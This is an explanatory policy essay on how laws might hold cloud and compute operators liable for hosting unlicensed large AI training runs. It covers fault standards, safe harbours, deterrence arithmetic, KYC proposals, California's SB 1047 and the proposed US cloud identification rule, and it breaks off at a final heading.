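# Due Diligence, Safe Harbours and Penalties for Compute Operators That Host Unlicensed AI Training

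## What it means to hold a compute operator responsible for an unlicensed training run

Training a large AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and many developers rent those chips. A compute operator is any firm that supplies computing power at that scale, to customers or to itself. If governments required a licence to train models above a certain size, they could punish both a developer that trained without one and the operator whose chips were used. Rules on operator liability would set out what an operator must have known to be liable, which checks would excuse it, what it must report and what penalties it would face.

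In a hypothetical case, the law sets the licensing threshold at 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). A young company, Pell Research, rents 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips from a cloud company, Harrow Cloud, for 100 days and trains a model on them without a licence. This exceeds the threshold, because *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 60,000 H100s running at 34% of their peak speed would perform 10^26 operations in about 90 days. Harrow's files contain some warning signs. Pell rented the chips through three accounts of 20,000 each, all with the same billing address, and no single account was large enough to reach the threshold. Pell's registered owner is a holding company, and nobody at Harrow checked who owns it. Pell once emailed a sales representative to ask whether Harrow reports usage totals to anyone. The licence number on the order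 form was left blank.

No international licence for AI training exists, so this section considers how liability could be designed. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). It affirms that all actors in the AI ecosystem are accountable according to their role, but it lists commitments for developers and none specific to compute operators. Two months earlier, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" for AI. The leaders of the United States and China were not among them. According to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026), the United States sees no need for global controls, while China does not oppose oversight within the UN.

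The United States has come closest to a licensing scheme so far. War on the Rocks reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person. The government also asked OpenAI to hold back a release, and ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* describes the result as a "de facto" licensing scheme. Those measures concerned who could use finished models, not the training of models.

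### Why the operator, and which operators

Punishing Pell alone may achieve little. By the time anyone notices the run, Pell could be an empty shell, or its founders could be in a country outside the treaty. Harrow has buildings, a bank balance and a reason to stay in business, and it can stop the run. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, note that a provider can shut off rented access at any point, whereas an exporter cannot take back a chip it has sold. Governments already use other intermediaries in this way. Heim and colleagues mention airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and turn some away, and banks, which must keep records and act against illicit money flows.

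Compute operators differ in what they control. A hyperscaler, one of the few companies running very large cloud data centres worldwide, typically controls the building, the servers and the software through which customers log in. A data-centre landlord supplies space, power and cooling for somebody else's machines. A server lessor owns machines and rents them out, often from a landlord's building. A reseller may own nothing and only sell on capacity. Operators also differ in how much of a customer's activity they can observe, which limits what a law can fairly expect of them.

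Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover AI developers that have their own data centres, since a developer could otherwise escape them by labelling its training as internal use. They also warn that the incentives to collude on false reports are unusually strong when the operator and developer are the same firm or close partners. But when a firm trains on its own machines, there is little question about what the operator knew, because the firm knows whether it has a licence. Operator liability would add a second penalty to the one the firm already faces as the developer. It is harder to design rules for an arm's-length operator like Harrow.

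### The ladder of fault

How much Harrow must have known to be held responsible depends on the legal standard. Lawyers rank these standards by how much an authority has to prove about the firm's state of mind. The table lists them from least to most proof required, with the facts changed slightly in each row.

| Rung | What the authority must prove | Harrow is liable if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability | The unlicensed run took place on the operator's machines | Pell trained there. Even a forged licence good enough to fool anyone would not help Harrow |
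| Negligence | A reasonably careful operator would have found out | Nobody compared the three accounts, and a competent billing team would have |
| Recklessness | The operator saw a serious risk and went ahead without good reason | An account manager noted that Pell might be over the threshold without a licence, and renewed the contract anyway |
| Wilful blindness | The operator believed the run was probably unlicensed and deliberately avoided confirming it | The head of sales, fairly sure that Pell had no licence, told staff not to ask for the number |
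| Actual knowledge | The operator knew | Pell's engineer mentioned that the regulator had refused the application, and Harrow left the cluster on |
| Intent | The operator wanted the unlicensed run to happen | Harrow itself suggested the three accounts, in return for shares in Pell |

On the original facts, Harrow is liable under a strict rule and very probably negligent. Recklessness is much harder to establish, because nothing in the files shows that anyone noticed the risk. Wilful blindness requires even more, since there must be both a belief and a decision not to check, though the exact test varies between legal systems.

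One difficulty is that Harrow's knowledge is split among its employees. The billing team has the shared address, the sales representative has the odd email, and the engineers may have seen three clusters constantly exchanging data, which suggests that the clusters are working on one job. Anyone who knew all of this would be suspicious, but nobody knew all of it. A law therefore has to settle whether a firm knows everything that its employees know between them. Saying that it does would stop a firm from staying innocent by keeping its departments apart, but it would also mean that a large company "knows" many things that no person in it could have acted on. One way round this is to list red flags, which are warning signs that oblige a firm to enquire further as soon as any employee sees one.

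A regime can also combine these standards. Heim and colleagues suggest that operators could report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Harrow might then have to report as soon as it had such grounds, be fined if it negligently failed to check, and face a criminal trial only if it knew the run was unlicensed.

Strict liability is attractive because the authority need not reconstruct what anyone at Harrow was thinking, and Harrow, which understands its own systems best, decides which precautions are worth paying for. But most of the evidence against Harrow is in its own logs. If taking care is no defence, an operator that looks hard and finds an unlicensed run in week ten has produced the evidence against itself, so it might prefer not to look.

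*Social Norms and Legal Design* is a theoretical comparison of strict and fault-based offences where people also care about their reputation and self-image. It finds that fault-based rules tend to make better use of those concerns. When the sanction is a fine and fault is not too costly to assess, the fault-based rule is better if convictions would be rare under optimal enforcement; otherwise liability should be strict. Unlicensed runs at this scale ought to be rare, which points towards a fault-based rule. But the result also assumes that the legal standard matches an existing social norm, and operators do not yet have a settled norm about checking for licences, which nobody currently issues.

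### Safe harbour, defence and mitigation

Suppose that Harrow did check its customers and the run happened all the same. Three devices could help it, and people often confuse them.

A safe harbour is a list of steps that lawmakers fix in advance. Suppose the list has four steps: identify the customer's real owners, confirm the licence number with the regulator, add up usage across linked accounts, and keep the logs for five years. If the operator, Harrow, took all four, it is not liable, even though its customer, Pell, passed the checks with a stolen licence number. A court would not consider whether a more careful operator would have done more.

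Under an adequate-procedures defence, which has no such list, Harrow is liable unless it proves after the event that its measures were good enough in the circumstances. The same four steps might satisfy a court if a small reseller had taken them but fall short for a cloud company of Harrow's size.

Mitigation reduces the penalty but leaves the operator liable. If Harrow checked nothing at the start but noticed the run in week ten, cut Pell off and told the regulator, its fine might fall by half, but the finding against it would stand.

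The choice between a safe harbour and a defence largely determines who bears the uncertainty. If the safe harbour is a fixed list of steps, Harrow knows what it must do when it signs the contract, but it has no reason to do more than the list requires. Lists also become outdated. The four steps above, for example, would miss a customer that splits its training among several cloud companies. A defence gives Harrow a reason to keep improving its checks, but Harrow learns whether it did enough only after it is accused, and its cautious lawyers may respond by refusing any customer that resembles Pell. How much either device matters depends on the liability standard. A safe harbour matters a great deal under strict liability, but an operator that doesn't know about the unlicensed training hardly needs one under a rule that punishes only actual knowledge.

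### Sanctions and the arithmetic of deterrence

At the mild end, an authority could warn Harrow, order it to fix its checks by a deadline, or publish a finding against it. It could fine Harrow a fixed sum or a share of its revenue, and make it hand over the rent that Pell paid. It could install an outside monitor at Harrow's expense, bar it from taking on new customers above some cluster size, or stop its supply of advanced chips. It could prosecute the company or its managers. At the severe end, it could withdraw Harrow's permit to operate, if operators are required to have one. Heim and colleagues raise the possibility of such a requirement, modelled on critical infrastructure, and suggest making the permit, or access to cutting-edge chips, conditional on compliance.

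How large does a penalty have to be? The standard starting point is the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in other activities. For a firm that counts only money and is indifferent to risk, this gives a simple condition for deterrence:

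p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the authority catches and punishes the breach, F is the penalty and G is the gain from the breach.

Pell rents 60,000 chips for 24 hours a day over 100 days, a total of 144 million chip-hours. At an invented price of $2 per chip-hour, Pell pays $288 million, of which Harrow might keep $50 million as profit. For the expected penalty to exceed that profit, the penalty must be more than $500 million if the chance of punishment is one in ten, or more than $100 million if it is one in two.

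Becker's "other activities" affect how large a penalty must be to deter Harrow. If a lawful customer was waiting for the same chips and would have brought Harrow a profit of $45 million, serving Pell instead earns it only $5 million more, and with a one-in-ten chance of being penalised, any penalty above $50 million deters. An operator is therefore most tempted to overlook warning signs when its machines would otherwise sit idle, and has little temptation when other customers are waiting.

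Both terms on the left-hand side, detection and the penalty, have limits. Detection is uncertain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that each provider's billing records and usage data cover only its own systems, and that they do not cover machines that developers keep on their own premises. Software that recognises training workloads also becomes less accurate when a customer spreads the training across providers. The penalty cannot exceed what the firm can pay. No fine can deter a reseller worth $30 million that stands to gain $50 million, even if the authority catches it every time. For such firms, a regime would need another measure, perhaps a deposit in advance or personal penalties for the owners.

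In theory, an authority can save money by inspecting less and raising fines enough to keep the expected fine the same. But Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that a change in the probability of punishment affects offending more than a change in its severity, and adds that none of the prominent theories explains why. If they are right, spot checks on operators would deter more than a higher maximum fine. The condition also does not determine how much enforcement is worth paying for. Becker aimed to minimise the total loss to society, including the cost of enforcement, which meant asking how many offences to permit. For unlicensed training, the answer depends on how much damage one run could do, and people disagree enormously about that.

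The same arithmetic shows how far the penalty must be reduced to encourage self-disclosure (reporting one's own breach before the authority finds it). With a penalty of $600 million and a one in ten chance of paying it, staying silent costs Harrow $60 million on average. If self-disclosure halved the penalty, Harrow would still have to pay $300 million, so a firm that counts only money would stay silent. A reduced penalty between $50 million and $60 million would give Harrow a financial reason to report and still leave the breach unprofitable. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* sets out the advantages of such schemes. The authority spends nothing on identifying those who report themselves, and they face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one.

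### Two ways to go wrong

A liability regime can fail by letting operators host unlicensed runs or by leading them to refuse lawful ones, but the penalties above apply only to hosting. If Harrow turns away a customer with a valid licence, Harrow loses some rent and the customer may lose a year's work, but no authority fines anyone. Over-refusal is a sensible response to this one-sided risk, and banks have long made a similar calculation.

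Anthropic's response to the June 2026 order shows how cautious a company can be. The order covered foreign persons, but War on the Rocks reports that Anthropic concluded it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 30 June.

The small number of frontier developers should limit such refusals in training, though probably by less than it seems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes that only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky frontier systems, estimates that only a few companies can do frontier runs, and that each makes one or two a year. But Harrow has to decide before the run starts, when it cannot be sure who will cross the threshold, and a new company with foreign investors and a complicated ownership chart looks much like Pell on paper. *Toward a Global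 Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require cloud providers to deny compute above the threshold to unverified users, so a slow or incomplete check would also lead to refusal. If an authority has to prove less about Harrow's state of mind, Harrow will generally host fewer unlicensed runs but turn away more lawful customers.

### Where the evidence comes from

No authority has run an international training-licence regime, so the evidence has to come from plans and from related fields. The nearest thing to a blueprint is research proposing that cloud companies enforce licences. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and a proposed US rule on identifying foreign cloud customers show how parts of that blueprint looked when drafted as law. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 matters for its knowledge standard, because it deals with compute directly.

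The older fields have enforcement records. Britain's "failure to prevent" offences make the firm prove that its procedures were adequate. US copyright law gave internet providers a safe harbour, and the litigation between Cox and Sony tested its limits. Export-control settlements show what self-disclosure is worth in money terms. The clearest precedent for over-refusal is banks' practice of closing whole classes of accounts. TD Bank, Wells Fargo and the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE were each so large that the authorities would hesitate to close them, which is also true of a hyperscaler. The cases of MoneyGram, TSB and Binance involve penalties for individual officers and executives. The chip rental chains of Southeast Asia raise a problem that Harrow's case leaves out, because a landlord, a server lessor and a reseller may each have only part of the information that Harrow had in full.

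## Research proposals for cloud companies as licence enforcers

In 2023 researchers began to propose that cloud companies police AI training, partly because of a gap in US export controls. Chinese companies could not buy the best US chips, but they could rent them over the internet, and no US rule made cloud companies verify who was renting. Later proposals went further, and some would have operators help enforce a worldwide halt. The research is fairly detailed on which checks are feasible, but much less so on what should happen to an operator that skips them.

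### Identity checks above a threshold

Egan and Heim based their 2023 scheme on banks' know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which require a bank to identify and verify a customer and its real owners before serving it. They wanted the US Commerce Department to require the same of compute operators, but only for customers whose usage passed a set number of FLOP. They suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, then one of the most advanced models, so that the checks would affect only a handful of developers. Operators could calculate usage from the chip-hours they bill, without looking at customers' code or data.

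A customer above the threshold would give the operator its incorporation papers, the names of its directors, and details of anyone who controls it or owns at least 25% of it. It would also describe in general terms why it wanted the computing power. The operator would check these details against government registries and report high-risk customers to the government. Signs of high risk might include unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing power than the leading models need. Under this scheme, Harrow would have had to find out who owned Pell's holding company.

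Whether Harrow would have noticed that Pell was a large customer depends on how fast it assumed Pell's chips ran. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. At 100%, the operator would cut off any customer that had not passed the checks. Pell's 60,000 chips perform about 1.1 × 10^26 operations in 100 days if they run at 34% of their peak speed, so each of its three accounts reaches only 37% of the threshold and triggers no warning. If Harrow instead assumed full speed, which real training runs do not achieve, it would put each account at 109% and check all three. So a law that relies on these totals has to specify what speed operators should assume. It also has to require operators to look for single customers posing as several, which Egan and Heim do ask for.

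### From keeping records to refusing service

Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for operators in 2024. As securers, operators protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they store data on who used how much computing power. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and whether their activities match their declarations. As enforcers, they restrict or cut off customers who break the rules.

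The simplest way to enforce a licence regime would be a law forbidding operators to provide computing power above the threshold until the developer proved that it had the necessary approval. Under such a law, Harrow could not have accepted an order form with a blank licence number. Operators could also slow a customer's access during an investigation, which they already have the technical means to do. But Heim and colleagues acknowledge that operators lack a formal rule on who may use computing power at what scale, and an official channel to a regulator who could confirm that a licence is real.

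Heim and colleagues think that a well-chosen threshold would make it very hard for a developer to avoid the rule by splitting its training among several operators. If the threshold is just above the computation used to train the largest existing models, and the next generation needs about ten times as much, a developer would need more than ten operators to stay below the threshold at each one. Few companies have enough chips to be one of them.

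I doubt this would have stopped Pell, whose run is only about 11% over the threshold, so splitting it between two suppliers would be enough to keep each part under. Splitting has also become easier since 2024. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites 2025 research from Google DeepMind in which large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips, with comparable results. Operators would have to share customer information to catch a split run, and Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict this.

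### Can an operator recognise a training run?

Chip-hour totals show how much computing power a customer rented, but not how they used it. The same cluster can train a new model or run a finished one for users (inference). Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs to leave a recognisable pattern of tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between them and little traffic with the outside internet. Six commercial providers told them in interviews that operators often already collect this kind of data to improve their services.

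The experimental evidence is encouraging but limited. Researchers at MIT published measurements from more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips, and classifiers trained on that dataset distinguished ten types of model architecture with 95% accuracy. Identifying a frontier training run, let alone an unlicensed one, is a different task. Heim and colleagues add that the result may not hold in a commercial data centre. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so the software and data were probably more uniform than real customers' would be, and the studies covered only a few hardware set-ups and scales. Heim and colleagues also caution that a 5% error rate may be too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

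Suppose Harrow checks 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are unlicensed training runs, and its classifier gets 5% of the unlicensed runs and 5% of the lawful jobs wrong. It flags nine or ten of the unlicensed runs and about 50 lawful jobs, so only about one alarm in six is correct. Such an alarm isn't a reasonable basis for saying that Harrow "knew" about a run. It would be more sensible to treat the alarm as a red flag, so that Harrow is at fault if it ignores the alarm but not if it investigates and finds a plausible explanation.

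Customers may also disguise their training, such as by using less efficient algorithms that produce a different pattern. This wastes computing power, which may deter some of them when a run costs tens of millions of dollars. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend combining methods. The customer declares what it is doing, software checks the declaration against the measurements, and staff follow up when the result is inconclusive. The declaration is also useful for liability, because a false one gives the operator some evidence that the customer deceived it.

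### When the operator has a stake in the developer

These checks work best when the operator has no interest in the run going ahead. But many leading developers own their data centres, as Google does, or have close financial ties to their cloud provider. Heim and colleagues cited OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon as examples, and noted that the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024. Both partners profit from rapid progress, so both may gain from a false report.

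Their suggested remedies include whistleblower schemes, direct inspections by the regulator, rules to keep operators sufficiently independent of their customers, and the use of antitrust law to limit the partnerships in which the incentive to collude is strongest. For a fully integrated firm, inspections seem the most important of these. Billing records are the hardest evidence for a customer to falsify, but a firm that trains on its own machines controls any internal record of its usage.

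An operator's partial ownership of its customer creates a problem for the knowledge standard. Suppose Harrow had bought a fifth of Pell's shares a year before the run, without suggesting the three accounts. An authority that had to prove actual knowledge would still need to show that somebody at Harrow knew there was no licence, even though an investor of that size has probably seen the company's plans. The law could presume knowledge when an operator owns more than a certain share of its customer, and let the operator try to prove otherwise. Heim and colleagues call for extra scrutiny of operators and customers with such ties, but do not propose a different standard of liability for them.

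### From oversight to prohibition

Heim and colleagues built on President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which told the US Commerce Department to make cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Two proposals from later that year were aimed at stopping large training runs altogether.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* proposes keeping KYC checks and adding controls to the chips themselves. Under "offline licensing", a chip performs a fixed number of operations and then stops or slows down until its owner obtains a new licence from the authority. A version based on firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, might be ready within a year, though a skilled attacker could tamper with it or forge a licence. If such chips worked, an authority could look for evidence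 of tampering instead of having to prove what Harrow knew about Pell.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban all training above 10^24 FLOP. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips.

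These limits are far below the 10^26 in Harrow's case. At the speed that Heim and colleagues assume, Pell's cluster would pass 10^22 operations in 13 minutes and 10^24 in about 22 hours, while 16 chips would need about 34 days to reach 10^22. An operator that noticed the run in week ten, or even on the second day, would be too late. The operator would therefore have to carry out almost all of its duty before switching the machines on.

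If the inspectors were in Harrow's building and also missed the run, Harrow could reasonably argue that it had relied on them. A treaty would have to specify whether their presence excuses the operator. It might excuse only operators that gave inspectors complete and accurate records. The main text of Scher and colleagues' paper describes enforcement measures between countries, which start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and escalate to disrupting a dangerous project. These measures may deter a government from sheltering Pell, but they do not establish how a national court should treat Harrow.

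No government has adopted this text. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) still presents it as an example of a possible agreement. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, is also explicitly illustrative, and its drafters write that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

### Privacy and the case for billing data

The Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that restricts government searches, may limit how closely a law can make operators look at their customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell encryption and "confidential computing", in which the hardware hides data even from the operator while the chips process it. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring*, a student note in a Harvard law journal, that customers who use these protections can reasonably expect privacy under the amendment. Courts have not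 settled the point. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encrypting a text is more like translating it than locking it away, and so creates no such expectation.

The Fourth Amendment normally restricts only the government, but courts treat a company as the government's agent if it searches mainly to help the government. Lu compares AI training with images of child sexual abuse, which US law requires online platforms to report when they find them but not to search for. Several appeals courts have held that platforms that searched voluntarily were not government agents. By the same reasoning, a duty to report known unlicensed runs would probably survive a challenge, while a duty to search customers' training data might not.

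This affects how strict the knowledge standard can be. If operators must open customers' files to avoid a finding of negligence, the law pushes them into the searches that Lu thinks are vulnerable. The problem is much smaller if they only have to compare three invoices with the same billing address. Lu expects billing and usage figures to fall outside the Fourth Amendment's protection, because customers give them to the company in the ordinary course of business. The Supreme Court took this view of dialled telephone numbers in 1979.

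Lu also argues that forcing a company to write decryption tools would violate the First Amendment's protection of speech, because courts can treat computer code as speech. A requirement to report simple facts is easier to defend. This favours a licence check based on a licence number and a quantity of computing power over a rule that makes operators judge whether a model could be used maliciously.

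Billing data can show that Pell rented enough chips to break the law, but not that it did so. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much computation as the final training run, so even an honest developer's bill may overstate the size of the run. I think the best response is to require anyone who rents enough chips to cross the threshold to show a licence or explain why none is needed. Billing data is sufficient for that, but it would not expose a customer who falsely claimed to be doing inference. More detailed measurements could help, though Heim and colleagues warn that some of them might reveal details of the customer's data.

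An operator could not ordinarily be accused of wilful blindness for selling encryption that it cannot break, because customers have many legitimate reasons to want privacy. But the accusation could be made if an account manager already suspected Pell and moved it to an encrypted service to avoid learning more.

### Which breach, and what penalty?

A law can penalise an operator for failing to carry out the checks or for hosting an unlicensed run. The difference matters greatly to a careful operator deceived by a customer. Egan and Heim follow the banking model, in which the offence is failing to carry out the checks. The list of checks would therefore work much like a safe harbour, and the records they want operators to keep could prove that Harrow had followed it.

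A government that wanted to prevent every unlicensed run might prefer to penalise hosting itself. Harrow would then need a separate defence, which neither Egan and Heim nor Heim and colleagues provide. They also leave open how the law should treat carelessness. Egan and Heim recommend "non-trivial penalties for deliberate non-compliance", along with coaching from the regulator. On the original facts, Harrow's non-compliance was careless rather than deliberate, so it is unclear whether it would be fined or only coached.

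*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes penalties that rise from fines to access bans to criminal prosecution, but it does not specify what an operator must have known at each stage. It also leaves unclear whether an access ban would stop a customer from renting chips or an operator from obtaining them, which for Harrow could be far worse than a fine. Its example of serious enforcement is the US Treasury's $1.3 billion fine against TD Bank in 2024 for systemic failures in the bank's KYC checks, which is weak evidence for how to penalise an operator that made one mistake with one customer.

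Egan and Heim's evidence on penalties comes from the Bank Secrecy Act, the US law that requires banks to report large cash transactions. Regulators did not enforce its reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting by banks rose sharply. The size of the penalty seems unlikely to have made the difference, since it was only 1% of the $50 million profit in Harrow's example. More probably, banks realised that they might be punished, which fits the view Becker reported that the probability of punishment matters more than its severity.

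This is a single episode, and more reports do not necessarily mean less money laundering. Failing to file a required report is also easier to prove than failing to notice that three customers are really one. Customers became more evasive after the penalty, and some split their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, much as Pell divided its chips among three accounts.

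## California's SB 1047 and the proposed US cloud identification rule

Two texts from 2024 put operators' duties into legal language, with deadlines and dollar amounts that the researchers had mostly left open. In January the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report large training runs. In August California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed. Neither text would have created a licence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a June version of SB 1047 in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The committee called the operators' duties "know your customer" requirements and said the bill did not set up a licensing regime.

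### What California asked of operators

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) mainly regulated the developers of "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Section 22604 required operators to write and follow procedures for any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. Under these procedures, the operator had to obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, and payment and contact details, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. Each time the customer used that much computing power again, the operator had to validate the details and repeat the assessment. It also had to log the internet addresses from which the customer connected, keep its records for seven years, give them to the state's Attorney General on request, and be able to promptly shut down any machines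 the customer was using to train or run models.

The bill did not require Harrow to act on the assessment. If Pell had told Harrow that it was training a covered model, Harrow could have recorded this and continued to host the run, because the bill did not ban such training. Harrow did not have to tell the Attorney General unless asked, and the bill did not specify when an operator should use its power to shut a customer down. Harrow could violate section 22604 only by lacking the procedures or failing to follow them, so hosting Pell's run did not in itself make it liable under that section.

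The operator's duty was strict in form. The clause did not require intent or recklessness, whereas auditors were liable for breaking most of the bill's audit rules only if they acted intentionally or recklessly. In practice, a lot would have depended on how thorough an "assessment" had to be. An operator might have met the duty by asking Pell and recording the answer.

The bill had no express safe harbour. An operator that followed the bill's procedures did not need one to avoid its fine, because it had committed no violation. But the bill left other laws in force and did not make compliance a defence, so somebody harmed by Pell's model could still have sued Harrow for negligence. The bill listed four considerations to help courts judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, such as how its safety plans compared with those of similar developers. It had no similar list for operators,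 only an instruction to consider industry best practices and official guidance.

Harrow might have complied fully and still missed the warning signs. The bill did not require operators to find out who owned a corporate customer, and it expressly let them accept a company's contact details in place of a named individual's. It also did not require them to add up usage across linked accounts. This made the trigger somewhat circular, because Harrow had to identify a customer that used enough computing power, but could not tell that Pell had done so until it knew the three accounts belonged to one customer.

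The bill's duties would not have applied to some operators large enough to host a covered run. It defined a computing cluster as machines joined by fast data-centre networking with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, so a cluster would need about 101,000 of them to qualify. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and the bill did not specify which to use. Pell's 60,000 chips would qualify only if their speed were measured on 8-bit numbers. A cluster of 50,000 would fall just short even on that measure, yet at 34% of its 16-bit peak it would perform 10^26 operations in about ten weeks.

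The June version would also have required operators to publish uniform prices and forbidden them to discriminate unlawfully in deciding who got access. These requirements might have limited over-refusal, but the final bill did not include them.

### The fine and the rent

For violating section 22604 an operator would have paid up to $50,000 the first time and up to $100,000 for each later violation, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations. How does this compare with what the operator earns? At 34% of its 16-bit peak, the H100 time needed to reach the threshold is:

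10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.34) ≈ 3.0 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 83 million chip-hours

At the invented price of $2 per chip-hour, the rent is about $165 million. Heim and colleagues' estimate of 60,000 chips for 90 days implies a slower chip and about 130 million chip-hours, and Pell rented for 144 million chip-hours. The table shows that the choice among these figures makes little difference. The price also makes little difference, because SB 1047 did not cover models that cost $100 million or less to train.

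| Basis for the rent | Rent | First fine as a share of rent | $10 million ceiling as a share of rent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The bill's minimum cost | Over $100 million | Under 0.05% | Under 10% |
| 83 million chip-hours at $2 | $165 million | 0.03% | 6% |
| 130 million chip-hours at $2 | $259 million | 0.02% | 4% |
| Pell's 144 million chip-hours at $2 | $288 million | 0.02% | 3.5% |

An operator would need about a hundred related violations to reach the ceiling, so a case with one customer and three accounts would probably stay far below it.

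The price matters more for whether the duty applied at all. If an H100 cost less than about $1.21 an hour, a run that only just passed 10^26 operations, using 83 million chip-hours, would cost less than $100 million and fall outside the bill. The bill also let the developer reasonably assess the cost, so the operator's duty depended partly on a figure that its customer controlled.

Harrow made $50 million from Pell, which is a thousand times the first fine and five times the ceiling. Under Becker's condition, neither would have deterred Harrow even if punishment were certain. If another customer had been waiting for the chips, and Harrow had gained only $5 million more by serving Pell instead, the ceiling would have deterred it if the chance of punishment were above one in two, but the first fine still would not have.

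This comparison is a little unfair to the bill, which did not forbid Harrow to serve Pell. Harrow could have carried out the checks and kept the customer, so skipping them saved only the cost of doing them. If that was $10,000 in staff time, a $50,000 fine deters whenever the chance of punishment is above one in five. Such a fine might well be adequate for making operators keep records. It would be far too small in a licensing law, where an honest check could lose Harrow the whole contract and the gain from not checking would rise from $10,000 to $50 million.

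If a developer's violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the market cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a $165 million run, these limits are $16.5 million and $49.5 million. The bill also required courts to disregard corporate structures that were set up to avoid liability and would frustrate recovery, which might have helped if Pell had turned out to be a shell company without assets.

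The Attorney General might also have sought the percentage penalty against an operator whose missing checks led to harm, because the clause referred to "a violation" without limiting it to developers. I doubt this would have succeeded, because the California Legislature had written a separate fine for operators. That fine does not appear in the committee's summary of the June version, so lawmakers may have added it to spare operators the larger penalty. The Attorney General could also have sought injunctions, damages and punitive damages for any violation. Damages would have mattered to Harrow if Pell's model had hurt somebody, but hardly at all if Harrow's only failing was an incomplete customer file.

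### Identifying foreign customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the federal proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), to carry out two presidential orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting US servers anonymously. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, report that an early attempt to turn that order into rules stalled when industry objected. The second order, which President Biden signed in 2023, added the reports on AI training.

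Egan and Heim wanted identity checks only for customers above a very high threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed them for every foreign customer, including one that rented a single server. Each cloud company would write a customer identification programme suited to its size and risks. Before opening an account, it would collect the customer's name, address, source of payment and contact details, and verify them well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. It would also identify the customer's real owners, using much the same ownership and control test as Egan and Heim. The programme would state when the company would refuse or close an account because it could not verify the customer. The company would keep the records for two years after the customer last used the account or closed it, compared with seven years in California.

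American customers were exempt, but a company had to use "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be American. This requirement would have applied to Harrow, which could not have known whether Pell was exempt until it found out who was behind the holding company.

Every year the company would certify to the Commerce Department that its programme met the rule. According to AGORA's online copy of the proposed text, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, the certification would have to give the number of foreign accounts the company had not verified, the dates it would close them, and the tools it used to detect large training runs. A false statement would itself be a violation, so certification would make it harder for a company to claim later that it had never considered the problem. The department could also demand the written programme within ten days, point out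 its shortcomings and set a deadline for fixing them.

A company could be exempted from the identification and certification duties if it set up a programme to deter abuse, with its own list of red flags, staff training and oversight by the board or senior managers. The Secretary of Commerce had to approve each programme in advance and could withdraw approval at any time. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public which "safe harbor activities" might justify an exemption, but the exemption offered less protection than that term suggests. It mostly replaced one set of duties with another. It did not cover the reports on AI training or the penalties, and it would not have protected a company that took every step and was deceived anyway.

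### Reporting a training run

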